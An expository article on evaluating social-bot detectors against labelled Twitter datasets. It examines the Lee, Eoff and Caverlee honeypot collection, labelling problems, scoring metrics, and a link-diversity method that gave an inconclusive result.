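# Testing bot detectors on labelled datasets: why bots that post ordinary-looking content are hard to find

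## Bots, content polluters and labelled collections

A social bot is a social media account run wholly or partly by software. The software usually works through the platform's programming interface (API). It can post, reply, repost and follow other accounts, on a timetable or in response to what others write. Nearly all research on social bots concerns Twitter, which became X in 2023, because for years Twitter gave outsiders fairly open access to its public data and Facebook did not. *Social Bots* (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023) surveys studies that found bots in arguments about elections, vaccines, climate change and share prices. It also mentions useful bots, such as accounts that pass on disaster information or new research papers.

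There are too many accounts to check by hand, so researchers build detectors, programs that sort accounts into bots and legitimate users. Most detectors are classifiers, which learn the difference from a labelled collection, or benchmark, in which each account is labelled as a bot or not. Researchers also use these collections to test the finished detectors. Social scientists then run detectors on their own data to remove bots or compare them with people. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, point to this practice in research on elections, misinformation and echo chambers. Wrong labels in a benchmark can therefore lead to wrong claims about, for example, an election.

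### Automation, harm and ordinary-looking content

The broad definition of a social bot given above follows Cresci, Yang and colleagues (2023), who in *Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* count every account that is "totally or partially automated". Other definitions add conditions. Ferrara, Varol and colleagues (2014), in *The Rise of Social Bots*, describe an algorithm that produces content and interacts with people while trying to emulate, and possibly alter, their behaviour. Stieglitz, Brachten and colleagues (2017), in *Do Social Bots Dream of Electric Sheep?*, reviewed 103 papers and concluded that the word "social" should be reserved for bots that closely imitate humans. Under that usage, an account that posts large numbers of identical advertisements is a bot but not a social bot. Some security researchers treat a social bot as an adversary by definition. The broad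 definition suits labelled collections better because they contain both crude spam bots and careful imitators.

The competing definitions mix three separate questions about an account: whether software runs it, whether it does harm, and whether its content looks ordinary, so that a reader would take its posts for a normal user's. Stieglitz and colleagues sort bots on a grid of intent and imitation. Gorwa and Guilbeault (2018), in *Unpacking the Social Media Bot*, separate how an account works, what it does and what people use it for. Ordinary-looking content is slightly different from imitation, because a bot can have it just by reposting what real people wrote.

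A bot that posts a storm warning whenever a weather service issues one is useful, and its posts are plainly formulaic. Stieglitz and colleagues classify similar bots, which post earthquake warnings, as benign with little or no imitation of humans. An automation detector should flag the storm-warning account, but a spam filter should leave it alone. Researchers disagree about labels even in cases this simple. Cresci and colleagues object that Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, labelled accounts as human even though those accounts post news headlines automatically.

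A person can do harm without any automation by pasting links to a fraudulent shop into other people's conversations. The posts may be repetitive, or chatty enough to pass as ordinary conversation. Gorwa and Guilbeault describe a paid form of this manual activity, in which clients hire "clickworkers" to spread political messages and to like and share content. The clickworkers' behaviour is human enough to get past spam filters and bot detectors. A detector that classifies such an account as human is right about automation, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to clean up the discussion.

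Business accounts are harder to classify. In *Who is Tweeting on Twitter*, Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues (2010) used "cyborg" for both bot-assisted humans and human-assisted bots, and found that companies and websites had registered a large share of them. Automated feeds produced most of these accounts' posts, and employees occasionally stepped in to talk to customers. Gorwa and Guilbeault observe that there is no agreed threshold for how much automation makes a person a cyborg, or how much human intervention makes a bot one. An evaluator who sees such an account answer a customer may therefore label it "human", while a detector built on the broad definition correctly labels it "bot". Cresci and colleagues point out that this mismatch inflates the detector's count of false alarms.

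Harmful bots that post ordinary-looking content cause the most trouble for testing. Ferrara and colleagues describe how such bots fill their profiles with material from the web, post at the hours a person would, and join popular discussions with on-topic text. Some copy a real user, interacting with that user's friends and posting on the same subjects at similar times.

### Two meanings of "content polluter"

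Some papers use the term "content polluters" instead of "bots", and two that matter for the cases ahead give it different meanings. In *Seven Months with the Devils*, Lee, Eoff and Caverlee (2011) wrote of "spammers, malware disseminators, and other content polluters". Their term covers accounts that post such material, whether the poster is a person or a program. In *Real-time Detection of Content Polluters in Partially Observable Twitter Networks*, Nasim, Nguyen and colleagues (2018) used it for bots that hijack a genuine discussion for political or advertising purposes. They were trying to predict protests in Australian cities from tweets, and these bots filled their data with noise.

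The human spammer with the fraudulent shop is a polluter under Lee and colleagues' definition but not under Nasim and colleagues'. The same is true of a bot that sends the same malware link all day without interfering in any discussion. A bot that adds a protest's tag to advertisements for lottery tickets meets both definitions, while the weather-alert bot meets neither.

People can disagree about business accounts even within one study. Nasim and colleagues asked three Twitter users to label accounts by hand. One treated very uniform posting as a sign of a bot, unless it seemed to come from "a carefully curated account for a business". But when the researchers checked the original tweets, they found businesses whose trade had nothing to do with Melbourne promoting themselves with the tag #melbourne, which they regarded as pollution.

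Definitions also change as researchers reuse collections. Ferrara and colleagues wrote that the decoys of Lee and colleagues had caught "thousands of social bots", and reported that the early detector Bot or Not? learned from that collection. Accounts labelled as content polluters thus became examples of automation. Cresci and colleagues call it conceptually flawed to judge a detector by a definition other than its own. They also accept that only a test on unfamiliar kinds of bot can show whether a detector generalises, so a useful test involves some mismatch. Researchers can at least state which definition produced the labels.

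### How a detector is scored

Researchers score a detector by running it on labelled accounts, preferably ones it was not trained on, and comparing its classifications with the labels. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 accounts in a collection are labelled "bot", and a detector flags 90 accounts as bots.

| | Flagged as bot | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled bot | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Labelled human | 30 | 870 | 900 |

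Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are labelled as bots, here 60 / 90, or 0.67. Recall is the share of labelled bots that the detector flags, here 60 / 100, or 0.60. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so it is low if either is low. Here it is 0.63. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of bots and humans that the detector classifies correctly, here (60/100 + 870/900) / 2, or 0.78.

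Plain accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector gets right, is 0.93 in this example. This is only slightly better than the 0.90 that a program would score by calling every account human. That program's balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the level of chance.

The F1 score has the opposite weakness because it leaves out humans the detector correctly identified. Hays and colleagues warn that this makes the score misleading when bots outnumber humans. One collection they examined, from the 2018 American midterm elections, contains 42,446 bots and 8,092 humans. Labelling every account in it a bot would give an F1 score of 0.91, again with a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

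Balanced accuracy does not depend on the proportion of bots in a collection, so it is useful for comparing collections but does not predict well how a detector will perform in use. If only 10 of the 1,000 accounts were bots and the detector's error rates stayed the same, it would find 6 of the bots and wrongly flag 33 people. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.78, but precision would fall to 0.15.

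All of these numbers measure agreement with the labels. If 20 of the 30 flagged accounts that were labelled human are actually disguised bots, the detector's true precision is 80 / 90, or 0.89, but the published figure is still 0.67. A weaker detector that missed the same disguised bots as the labellers would have scored higher.

### Where labels come from

Researchers have several ways of making the labels:

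- Lee and colleagues put 60 decoy accounts (honeypots) on Twitter for seven months and gathered about 36,000 candidate polluters that took the bait.
- The makers of a collection, or crowdworkers whom they pay, read each account's profile and posts and mark it as bot or human.
- Some researchers buy followers from online sellers and label whatever the sellers deliver as fake.
- Others rely on the platform's own suspensions, as Grier, Paxson and Song (2011), in *Suspended Accounts in Retrospect*, did with 1.1 million accounts that Twitter had suspended.
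- Others again run an existing detector, commonly Indiana University's Botometer, and count every account above some chosen score as a bot.

Smaller collections draw on blacklists of malicious links, or on bots whose owners openly declare them.

Each of these methods favours certain bots. Decoy accounts attract bots that approach strangers indiscriminately, but may miss a bot that works only inside one political discussion. Buying bots finds only the kinds that are for sale. Suspensions cover only accounts that the platform has already recognised, and labels from an existing detector cover only the kinds of bot it has learned to detect. Hand-labelling could in principle cover any account, and most collections rely on it, so their quality depends heavily on how accurately people label the accounts.

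The evidence on how reliably people can label bots is mixed. Ferrara and colleagues report an experiment on Facebook and the Chinese network Renren in which the majority vote of several hired workers almost never wrongly flagged a real user. Hays and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators largely agreed with one another. Agreement is limited evidence of accuracy, though, because people who share a wrong idea of what a bot looks like will also agree. Hays and colleagues also cite findings that annotators tend to label accounts with opinions opposed to their own as bots.

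Comments from the labellers in the study by Nasim and colleagues explain some of the difficulty. One called it "a really hard task". Another struggled with accounts that posted nothing suspicious of their own but retweeted a lot of polluting tweets. One labeller noticed only after a while that a group of accounts were all posting the same content, and had probably missed some of them. Yang and colleagues make the general point that coordinated accounts often look normal when examined individually, which is how most hand-labelling is done.

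Gorwa and Guilbeault note that academics cannot see IP addresses, sign-in emails or browser fingerprints, so they can never be fully certain that an account is a bot. Public data have also been harder to get since X ended free access to its API in 2023.

Platforms see more than outside researchers, but careful operators can disguise an IP address, and there are too many accounts to inspect closely. While Elon Musk was negotiating to buy Twitter, the company estimated that bots made up under five per cent of its monetizable users, and Musk estimated a much higher share. Popli (2022), in *What the Twitter Whistleblower Report Means for Elon Musk*, reported that a disclosure by Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief, seemed to support Musk. The dispute was partly about definitions and money, but it would have been hard to sustain if Twitter had held an undisputed list of bots.

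Suspensions show the same uncertainty on a smaller scale. Nasim and colleagues flagged 849 accounts in tweets from 2015 and 2016, and by April 2017 Twitter had suspended 153 of them, or 18 per cent. Twitter may have missed most of the polluters, or the method may have wrongly flagged many accounts.

This uncertainty most affects bots with ordinary-looking content, because labellers use content to decide whether an account is a bot. Chu and colleagues marked an account as human when they found evidence of "original, intelligent, specific and human-like contents". Their signs of a bot included duplicate posts, spam links, a lack of original content and mass following. A bot that posts varied, sensible text and follows few people meets the standard for a human, and a careful labeller will mislabel it more confidently if it is better disguised.

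Bots that look partly human may be left out of a labelled collection altogether. Chu and colleagues discarded the accounts that they found difficult or uncertain to classify, and kept 1,000 humans, 1,000 bots and 1,000 cyborgs for training and the same number of each for testing. Other teams have excluded accounts on which their annotators disagreed. This makes the labels cleaner but removes borderline accounts from the test. In the example of 1,000 accounts above, suppose the makers of the collection had set aside another 50 bots as too hard to classify, and that the detector would have missed all of them. Its recall over all the bots would be 60 / 150, or 0.40, but the published figure would still be 0.60.

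## The honeypot collection of Lee, Eoff and Caverlee

Decoy accounts let researchers find suspects without judging accounts by how they look. Researchers set up an account that real users have no reason to approach, and treat any account that approaches it as a suspect. Webb, Caverlee and Pu brought this idea from computer security to social networks in *Social Honeypots*. They put 51 profiles on MySpace, identical except for location, and received 1,570 friend requests in the four months from October 2007. Lee, Caverlee and Webb then tried decoys on Twitter in *Uncovering Social Spammers*, and collected data on 500 accounts in August and September 2009.

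The honeypot collection came from a much longer deployment that began that December. Lee and colleagues published the study, *Seven Months with the Devils*, in 2011, and Lee (2013) reprinted it in a doctoral thesis, *Combating Threats to the Quality of Information in Social Systems*. The study produced a single collection, which later papers call caverlee-2011.

### Building the collection

The team ran 60 decoys on Twitter from 30 December 2009 to 2 August 2010 and recorded the accounts that followed or otherwise interacted with them. *Deploying South African Social Honeypots on Twitter* (Cornelissen, Barnett and colleagues, 2018) reports that each decoy could post plain text, a reply to another decoy, a link, or a tweet on one of Twitter's ten most popular topics. It describes the posts as gibberish, meant to attract programs and put off people. But MIT Technology Review's *Phony Twitter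 Profiles Aim to Outwit Spammers* reported that the decoys drew their posts from 120,000 real tweets. If so, a person had written each post and only the sequence made no sense, so someone who saw one or two posts could have taken the decoy for a real user.

It is unclear exactly how many accounts the decoys caught. Lee reports that they attracted 36,043 users, that 5,773 of these (24 per cent) followed more than one decoy, and that 23,869 remained after the team removed them. But 5,773 is 16 per cent of 36,043, and subtracting it leaves 30,270. The 24 per cent is correct only as a proportion of 23,869.

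The figures would agree if 36,043 were the number of contacts and 23,869 the number of distinct accounts, with the team removing repeat contacts but keeping the accounts. The 5,773 repeat followers would then have approached about three decoys each, which is plausible, since one account approached 27. If so, the collection includes the accounts that followed strangers most indiscriminately, but on a literal reading the team removed them.

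In the paper's abstract, an account that contacts a decoy is only a "candidate" polluter. Lee, Eoff and Caverlee argue that users who kept to Twitter's rules had no reason to contact a decoy, so labelling by decoy should produce no more errors than labelling by hand. Some evidence supports this. Twitter eventually suspended 5,562 of the 23,869 accounts (23 per cent), on average 18 days after they contacted a decoy. The researchers also inspected groups of the remaining accounts and found that they posted pornography, posted only promotional material, or followed large numbers of users and soon unfollowed them.

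The team then removed accounts that Twitter had suspended within about two hours of their contact with a decoy, because Twitter could already deal with those. This left 22,223 polluters. The filter made the collection more useful for testing, since it took out some of the crudest spammers. But it also removed 1,646 labels that Twitter had confirmed by suspending the accounts. About 3,900 of the remaining polluters had been suspended at some point. For the other 18,307, or 82 per cent, the label is based on the decoys and Lee's inspection.

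For the legitimate class, the team drew a random sample of 19,297 Twitter users and watched them for three months. They labelled the 19,276 who were still active and not suspended at the end as legitimate. Lee chose this method because labelling by hand would have been slow and prone to error. The two classes therefore came from different procedures, since accounts were labelled polluters for approaching a decoy.

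### Disguised accounts among the polluters

To find out what the decoys had caught, Lee ran expectation-maximisation, an algorithm that groups similar items without any labels to learn from. It produced nine clusters. Lee examined them by hand, concentrating on the largest, and described four types of polluter:

- Duplicate spammers post nearly identical tweets, with or without links.
- Duplicate @ spammers also repeat themselves, but insert other users' names so that Twitter delivers the tweets to people who do not follow them.
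- Malicious promoters advertise online businesses, marketing and financial offers, and post greetings and thanks between the adverts.
- Friend infiltrators have profiles and tweets that look legitimate. They follow many people, count on a good number to follow back out of courtesy, and start spamming once they have an audience.

Malicious promoters and friend infiltrators post ordinary-looking content that makes bots hard to find. In one of Lee's examples, a friend infiltrator thanks people for following "a newbie". Another account shown in the thesis followed 35,230 users and had 33,315 followers. Its page mixed adverts for a program that manages Twitter accounts with a complaint about a waitress who had overcharged for lunch, and the complaint alone would have given no reason to suspect the account. The adverts went out through Twitter's API and the complaint through a phone app, so a person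 and a program may have shared the account.

Friend infiltrators are also hard to detect because they follow people first and spam later. A decoy may catch one while it is still gathering followers, so its stored tweets could all be harmless. A detector that reads only tweets would then find no sign of spam, even though the label "polluter" was a correct prediction of what the account would do later.

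So the collection does contain disguised accounts, but it does not label them by type, and Lee does not say how many accounts belonged to each type. *Data Acquisition*, a page from a student project that used the released files, describes their contents. One file lists the polluters and another the legitimate users. The columns give each account's ID, dates, numbers of followers, followed accounts and tweets, and the lengths of its name and profile description. Further files contain the tweets and a record of how many accounts each user followed over time.

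A tester can therefore measure a detector's recall over all the polluters but not over the friend infiltrators alone. If friend infiltrators made up 5 per cent of the polluters, a detector that missed all of them and caught every other polluter would have a recall of 95 per cent, and the tester could not tell from the labels that all the misses were of one type. Nasim and colleagues, who tried their own method on this collection in 2018 and called the result inconclusive, also had no type labels.

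A researcher could try to recover the types from the stored tweets. Duplicate spammers should be easy to identify, but separating a friend infiltrator from a talkative real user would mean hand-labelling the hardest cases. Repeating Lee's clustering would not be enough to recover the types, because Lee grouped nine clusters into four types by judgement. The dataset's columns also lack the lists of who followed whom, which Lee's clustering could use.

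### How well a classifier separated the two classes

Lee tested 30 classification algorithms by ten-fold cross-validation. This procedure splits the accounts into ten parts, trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats until every part has served as the test. Accuracy was between 95 and 98 per cent for 25 of the algorithms. The best, a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, reached 98.42 per cent. Lee then raised this to 98.62 per cent by combining random forests into larger ensembles.

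The classifiers worked from four groups of features:

- Profile features were the lengths of the account's name and description, and its age.
- Friendship features included how many accounts it followed, how many followed it, and how far the two groups overlapped.
- Content features counted tweets, links and mentions of other users, and measured how repetitive the tweets were.
- The history feature measured how much the number of followed accounts changed from one hourly reading to the next.

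To imitate polluters who learn to hide some of these signals, Lee also trained the random forest on only some of the groups.

| Features used | Accuracy | Polluters missed, of 22,223 | Legitimate users flagged, of 19,276 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups | 98.42% | 301 | 354 |
| Friendship only | 96.46% | 510 | 958 |
| Content only | 86.39% | 2,811 | 2,837 |
| History only | 85.34% | 4,130 | 1,950 |
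| Profile only | 76.17% | 6,007 | 3,882 |
| All except friendship | 95.42% | 878 | 1,022 |
| Profile and content | 88.61% | 2,469 | 2,256 |

Friendship features alone did nearly as well as all the features combined, while content features alone missed one polluter in eight. The most informative feature was the spread (standard deviation) of the ID numbers of the accounts a user followed. Twitter gave every account a number, and someone who follows strangers at random will follow accounts with numbers from across the whole range. The spread averaged 35.6 million for polluters and 19.4 million for legitimate users. Polluters also followed an average of 2,212 accounts, compared with 327 for legitimate users.

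The content features capture little of what a tweet means. They measure things like how many links an account posts (polluters averaged 0.65 per tweet and legitimate users 0.21) and how much it repeats itself. An account that posted varied text with few links would look normal on nearly all of them. The classifier reached 86 per cent accuracy without friendship data, which suggests that many of the polluters in the collection were not well disguised.

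Lee, Eoff and Caverlee concluded from the 95.42 per cent in the table that the classifier did not depend on any single signal, and that polluters could escape it only by behaving more like legitimate users. But the history feature also reflects following, since it picks up accounts that follow people in bulk and then drop them. With both groups of features removed, accuracy falls to 88.61 per cent. Removing features is also a weak test of evasion, because the accounts had not tried to hide the remaining signals, whereas a polluter who knew about the classifier might change several habits at once.

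High accuracy under cross-validation shows that the two classes differ, but the difference may come partly from how the team gathered them. Every polluter in both the training and test parts had approached a decoy. Hays and colleagues later found that a rule of two questions separates the two classes in this collection almost completely.

Lee, Eoff and Caverlee recognised the problem and ran a separate test. Twitter users could report spammers by mentioning the account @spam. For four months, the researchers searched for these reports every 20 minutes and collected data on the accounts named in them. They kept the 2,833 accounts that Twitter later suspended. A random forest trained on the honeypot collection detected 96.75 per cent of them, and an ensemble of random forests detected 98.37 per cent, missing 46.

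This is better evidence than the cross-validation, because the test accounts were not collected through decoys. But the test set contained no legitimate users, so accuracy here is the same as recall, and a program that called every account a polluter would have scored 100 per cent. The test accounts were also ones that a user had noticed and Twitter had agreed to suspend, so the result is weak evidence about bots that readers take for people.

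All 46 accounts that the classifier missed had a low spread of ID numbers among the accounts they followed and among their followers. Twitter had suspended most of the 46 soon after the first report, so the team had no history data for those. Most of the accounts with enough history had contacted people by mentioning them in tweets instead of following them. The classifier therefore missed accounts that had not followed strangers as its training examples had.

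### Which accounts the decoys could catch

In describing that test, Lee explains that spammers reported by users might behave differently from those in the collection because "they may never follow another account as our honeypots require". The honeypots recorded only accounts that contacted them, which were mostly accounts that followed strangers in bulk, along with some that messaged strangers.

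Lee's decoys posted random messages and joined no discussions, so a bot that works inside one political discussion could post hundreds of times a day without encountering one. Beskow and Carley (2018), in *Its All in a Name*, make the same point about bots that intimidate chosen targets by following and messaging them. The bots that Nasim and colleagues were looking for also had little reason to approach a decoy.

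The mismatch showed in a 2015 competition in which DARPA, the American defence research agency, asked four teams to find bots that had infiltrated an anti-vaccine network on Twitter. Beskow and Carley report that most teams tried to train their detectors on existing data, mainly from honeypots. The teams then used various techniques to identify a first set of bots in the competition data, and trained classifiers to find the rest.

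Other decoys have caught different kinds of account, depending on the bait. In *A Taste of Tweets*, Yang, Zhang and Gu gave their decoys different habits to learn how spammers choose targets. In a review of that work, Cornelissen and colleagues note that decoys tweeting about trending topics or using hashtags attracted the most accounts, and those tweeting about current affairs attracted the fewest. If that holds generally, decoys work least well in the political discussions where social scientists most want to find bots.

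With the right bait, decoys can catch bots that post ordinary-looking content. In *TBTrackerX*, Akhtar, Masood and colleagues (2026) studied bots on X that stay quiet until someone uses a particular word. In March 2024 their decoy posted short messages, such as a request for help with a cryptocurrency wallet, each containing one of ten trigger words. In a month 2,647 accounts replied. Many of the replies read like helpful advice, and bots working together varied the wording to get past duplicate filters. Lee's decoys could have caught such bots only if a random tweet happened to include a trigger word. But the researchers had to know the trigger words beforehand, and they started from 30 that academics, journalists and platforms had already reported, so they too would have missed a campaign that nobody had noticed.

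Spammers may also learn to recognise decoys. Webb and colleagues received only 299 of their 1,570 friend requests after 2 December 2007, and suspected that spammers had come to recognise profiles that rejected every request. Lee's decoys show no sign of such a decline, since the third-busiest day of the deployment was day 191. This suggests that the decoys were convincing, but we can't tell from it how many careful accounts avoided them from the start.

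### Polluters among the legitimate users

Polluters that never approached a decoy could still enter the collection through the random sample of ordinary users. The only safeguard was the three-month wait, during which Twitter suspended 21 of the 19,297 accounts and they were removed. The number of polluters left in the sample depends on how good Twitter was at suspending them.

If all 21 were polluters and Twitter suspended a share *s* of polluters within the three months, the sample originally held 21 / *s* polluters, and 21 / *s* − 21 of them remain under the label "legitimate". The table gives the number remaining for four values of *s*.

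| Share of polluters suspended | Polluters in the original sample | Polluters still labelled legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 37 | 16 |
| 23% | 90 | 69 |
| 15% | 140 | 119 |
| 2% | 1,050 | 1,029 |

Twitter suspended 23 per cent of the accounts that Lee's decoys caught (5,562 of 23,869). At that rate, about 70 polluters would remain hidden among the 19,276 accounts labelled legitimate, too few to matter. Beskow and Carley found that Twitter suspended about 15 per cent of 1.7 million accounts with randomly generated names over eight months. They judged nearly all of these accounts to be bots. Akhtar and colleagues found that X had suspended between 57 and 67 per cent of the malicious reply bots by the end of 2024, depending on the campaign.

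The 2 per cent rate is a guess about disguised accounts, and it leaves about 1,030 hidden polluters, or 5 per cent of the legitimate class. Nobody has measured the true rate, but there is reason to expect a low one. Lee notes that Twitter's definition of spam included posting mainly links and repeatedly following and unfollowing people, so Twitter had little cause to act against a bot that did neither. However, some of the 21 may have been real people who left Twitter, in which case fewer polluters remain at any given rate.

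Lee accepted that some polluters might have slipped into the legitimate class, but reasoned that they could only lower the measured accuracy, so the reported figure was a lower bound. This is true of hidden polluters that the classifier flags, because each correct flag counts as an error. Some of the 354 flagged users who were labelled legitimate may have been such polluters. But when the classifier passes a hidden polluter, the mistake counts as a success, so the reported accuracy is not necessarily a lower bound.

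If 1,030 hidden polluters were disguised well enough for the classifier to classify them all as legitimate, it would have made 1,685 errors instead of 655. Its true accuracy would be 95.9 per cent instead of 98.4, and its recall would fall from 98.6 to 94.3 per cent.

### From "content polluter" to "bot"

Lee's own web page *Datasets* lists the collection as "content polluters (spammers) and legitimate users". Later researchers renamed both classes. In *BotOrNot*, Davis, Varol and colleagues (2016) described the training data of that early detector, now called Botometer, as 15,000 "manually verified social bots" and 16,000 legitimate "(human) accounts". *Online Human-Bot Interactions* (Varol, Ferrara and colleagues, 2017) and *Data Acquisition* use similar words. The numbers are lower than Lee's because the Indiana researchers collected the accounts' tweets again and obtained them for only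 some of the accounts. The number of polluters fell by about a third and the number of legitimate users by about a sixth, presumably because more of the polluters had disappeared.

"Manually verified" overstates the checking, since Lee's manual work consisted of inspecting clusters, mainly the large ones. "Bot" is a bigger change, because nothing in the procedure tested whether software ran an account, so the new label misclassifies any human spammers in the collection. The label "human" can also be wrong. A harmless automated account, such as one that reposts news headlines, could easily have been in the random sample. Twitter would have had no reason to suspend it, so it would have been correctly labelled "legitimate" under Lee's definition and later mislabelled "human".

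No one knows how many of the polluters were automated, but two small pieces of evidence suggest that many were not. In an earlier experiment, Lee trained a classifier on accounts caught by the 2009 decoys and applied it to 3,000 other accounts. It flagged about 60 as spammers, and about a fifth of those were bots that posted through the API. Cornelissen and colleagues ran decoys in South African politics and scored the accounts they attracted with Botometer. It could score 284 accounts, and 85 of those (30 per cent) came out as automated.

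Neither figure applies directly to the 2011 collection. Many of the South African decoys followed people or reposted their tweets, and the technique that attracted the most accounts was following users who had posted on a political topic from South Africa. Some of those users probably just followed back, and ten of the accounts caught were verified, meaning Twitter had confirmed that they belonged to a public figure or a company. The 2011 decoys did not behave like ordinary users, so they probably attracted fewer innocent people. Botometer is also not a fully independent check here, because it was trained on the honeypot collection. Still, Cornelissen and colleagues sensibly argue that a decoy finds low-quality accounts worth investigating, and that deciding which of them are bots is a separate task.

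Varol and colleagues took a detector trained on the honeypot collection and tested it on newer accounts, but relabelling and age together make the result hard to interpret. They measured the detector's AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was 0.95 under cross-validation on the honeypot collection. They then sampled 3,000 accounts that had been active in late 2015 and early 2016 and labelled them by hand as human, bot or undecided. On the accounts they labelled human or bot, the AUC fell to 0.85.

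Varol and colleagues attribute the drop to newer and more sophisticated bots. Their scores support this to some extent. With a detector trained on both sets, the honeypot bots mostly scored around 0.9 and the newer ones around 0.6, closer to the human accounts. But the two sets were also labelled differently. The 2011 labels were based on whether an account had approached a decoy, and the new ones on whether a volunteer thought the account looked automated. The volunteers agreed on only 75 per cent of the accounts that more than one of them labelled. Some of the drop could therefore come from the change of definition or from mistakes in the new labels, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

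## A link-diversity method that gave an inconclusive result

Nasim and colleagues built a detector for bots that stay inside one political discussion, which decoys are unlikely to catch. They then tried it on the honeypot collection and reported the outcome in three sentences, calling it inconclusive. Much of the difficulty in interpreting the result comes from differences between the honeypot data and the unusual set of tweets they had designed the method around.

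### Protest tweets without histories or networks

The team checked its protest forecasts against news analysts' record of actual protests. The bots' tweets got into the data because they matched the team's search terms. Before the team filtered out these tweets, the system predicted events that turned out to be about escorts or lottery tickets.

The team collected tweets dated January 2015 to December 2016, by keyword and location, for Adelaide, Brisbane, Melbourne, Perth and Sydney. The five cities have 83,709 tweets in total, and their user counts add up to 50,846, so a typical account appears only once or twice in a city's data.

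Twitter limited free access to its data and charged heavily for more, so the team had little beyond these tweets. It could not see an account's other tweets, and it knew how many followers each account had but not who they were. The team could not have calculated the most informative feature in Lee and colleagues' classifier, the spread of ID numbers among the accounts a user followed.

### From timing to links

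Nasim and colleagues first built a network that connected two accounts whenever both had tweeted on the day of a protest. Two accounts stood out because they tweeted rarely, but often on the same days as each other. The team looked up their full profiles and found that both were political bots.

The team then connected all accounts that had tweeted on the same day, whether or not there had been a protest. It ran the Louvain method, which divides a network into groups with many connections inside them and few between them. This produced two tightly connected groups, one of bots and one of news outlets. Newsrooms all report a protest on the day it happens, so their timing looks as coordinated as the bots' timing. One Melbourne group of bots also contained some legitimate accounts and some people who were tweeting about Victoria in the UK. The team concluded that relying on timing alone would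 misclassify legitimate accounts, so it turned to the links in the tweets.

### How the method scores a link

The link-diversity method has four steps:

1. Find the 20 links that appear most often in the whole collection.
2. For each link, list the accounts that posted it.
3. For each of those accounts, count the tweets that contain any link and subtract the tweets that contain this one. The result is the account's diversity score for the link.
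4. Calculate how unequal the scores are, using the Gini coefficient.

If an account posts 12 tweets containing links and three of them link to a particular news story, its diversity score for that story is 9. The team used only the 20 most common links because a rare link would hardly affect the forecasts. The method therefore does not cover bots that promote rarer links or bots that post no links.

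The idea is that legitimate users who share a popular link differ widely in what else they share. A newspaper may post dozens of other links and a casual reader none, so their scores are very unequal. Bots in one campaign behave alike, so their scores are nearly the same.

If *n* accounts posted the link and *d*ᵢ is the score of account *i*, the Gini coefficient is:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |dᵢ − dⱼ| / (2n Σᵢ dᵢ)

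The top of the fraction adds up the differences between all pairs of accounts, counting each pair twice. Take four accounts with scores of 0, 1, 9 and 30. The six differences are 1, 9, 30, 8, 29 and 21, which add up to 98, or 196 when counted twice. The scores add up to 40, so the bottom is 2 × 4 × 40 = 320, and G is 196 / 320, or 0.61. If all four scores were equal, the differences would all be 0, so G would be 0.

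| Diversity scores of four accounts | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0, 1, 9, 30 | 0.61 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| 30, 30, 30, 30 | 0 |
| 0, 0, 0, 5 | 0.75 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | undefined (0 / 0) |

The last three rows show a weakness in the coefficient, which measures whether accounts have similar scores, not whether those scores are low. Four activists who each shared 30 other links would look like a bot campaign. Three bots that post nothing but one spam link, plus a passer-by who shares it and five other things, would look legitimate. If every account posts only the one link, which is the simplest kind of campaign, the formula gives no result, and the team does not explain how it handled such cases. The team does warn that the coefficient "does not measure absolute inequality" and that its interpretation can vary.

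The team's second measure came from the study of city sizes. They fitted a curve to the scores of the accounts that shared a link and calculated R², the share of the variation that the curve explains. The curve fitted almost perfectly for a legitimate link but explained none of the variation for links posted by bots.

Nasim and colleagues plotted the scores for three example links. The legitimate one had a Gini coefficient of 0.8, and the two that bots posted had 0.32 and 0. The plotted scores do not quite match these coefficients. For the link with 0.32, the scores run from 1 to 2, and no set of scores in that range can have a coefficient above 0.17. They would match if the plots showed each score plus one, a common adjustment when data contain zeros. In that case, about two-thirds of the accounts behind the 0.32 link would have posted one other link and the rest none, and every account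 behind the link with a coefficient of 0 would have posted exactly one other.

The team also charted the coefficients of some widely shared links, labelling them by website, such as YouTube or the *Guardian*, rather than by page. If it counted all links that way, a reader who shared ten different *Guardian* articles and nothing else would have a diversity score of 0 for the *Guardian*.

### The 849 flagged accounts

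The method flags everyone who posted a link with a low coefficient, so a person who shared such a link once would be flagged along with the bots. Nasim and colleagues first treated these accounts as potential bots, then took the regular intervals at which the links appeared as confirmation. They do not give the coefficient below which a link counts as suspicious.

They ended up with 849 accounts, which they called content polluters. These accounts had posted about 7 per cent of the tweets, or roughly seven each, compared with one or two for everyone else.

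The best evidence that some of these accounts were bots comes from their account details, not their links. Someone created 109 of them, all political, on 20 February 2014 and gave them only 12 different names. Another eight date from 30 March 2016. They followed 4,099 accounts on average and had 1,112 followers, and the team describes them as accounts trying to become famous by attracting followers. Real users are very unlikely to produce such patterns by chance. But these 117 accounts are only 14 per cent of the total, and the evidence against the rest is their links and timing. Timing is weak evidence, since the team had already found that news outlets also tweet in sync.

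Other account features did little to distinguish the flagged accounts from the legitimate ones. Ferrara and colleagues had suggested that bots tend to have recent accounts and long names. The flagged accounts were younger on average, at 2.9 years compared with 4.2, but they were not new. Their names were about the same length, at 11 characters compared with 12.

### The trial on the honeypot collection

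The team had designed the method after studying the protest tweets, so they needed to test it on other data. The honeypot collection was an obvious choice because it was public and its two classes came from decoys and a random sample, independently of the new method.

The coefficient for both polluters and legitimate users "was around 0.5, hence we remain inconclusive", Nasim and colleagues write. It could not help to tell the two classes apart, and it lies between the 0.32 of a bot link and the 0.8 of a legitimate one. If the method had worked as it did on the protest tweets, the polluters would have had low coefficients and the legitimate users high ones.

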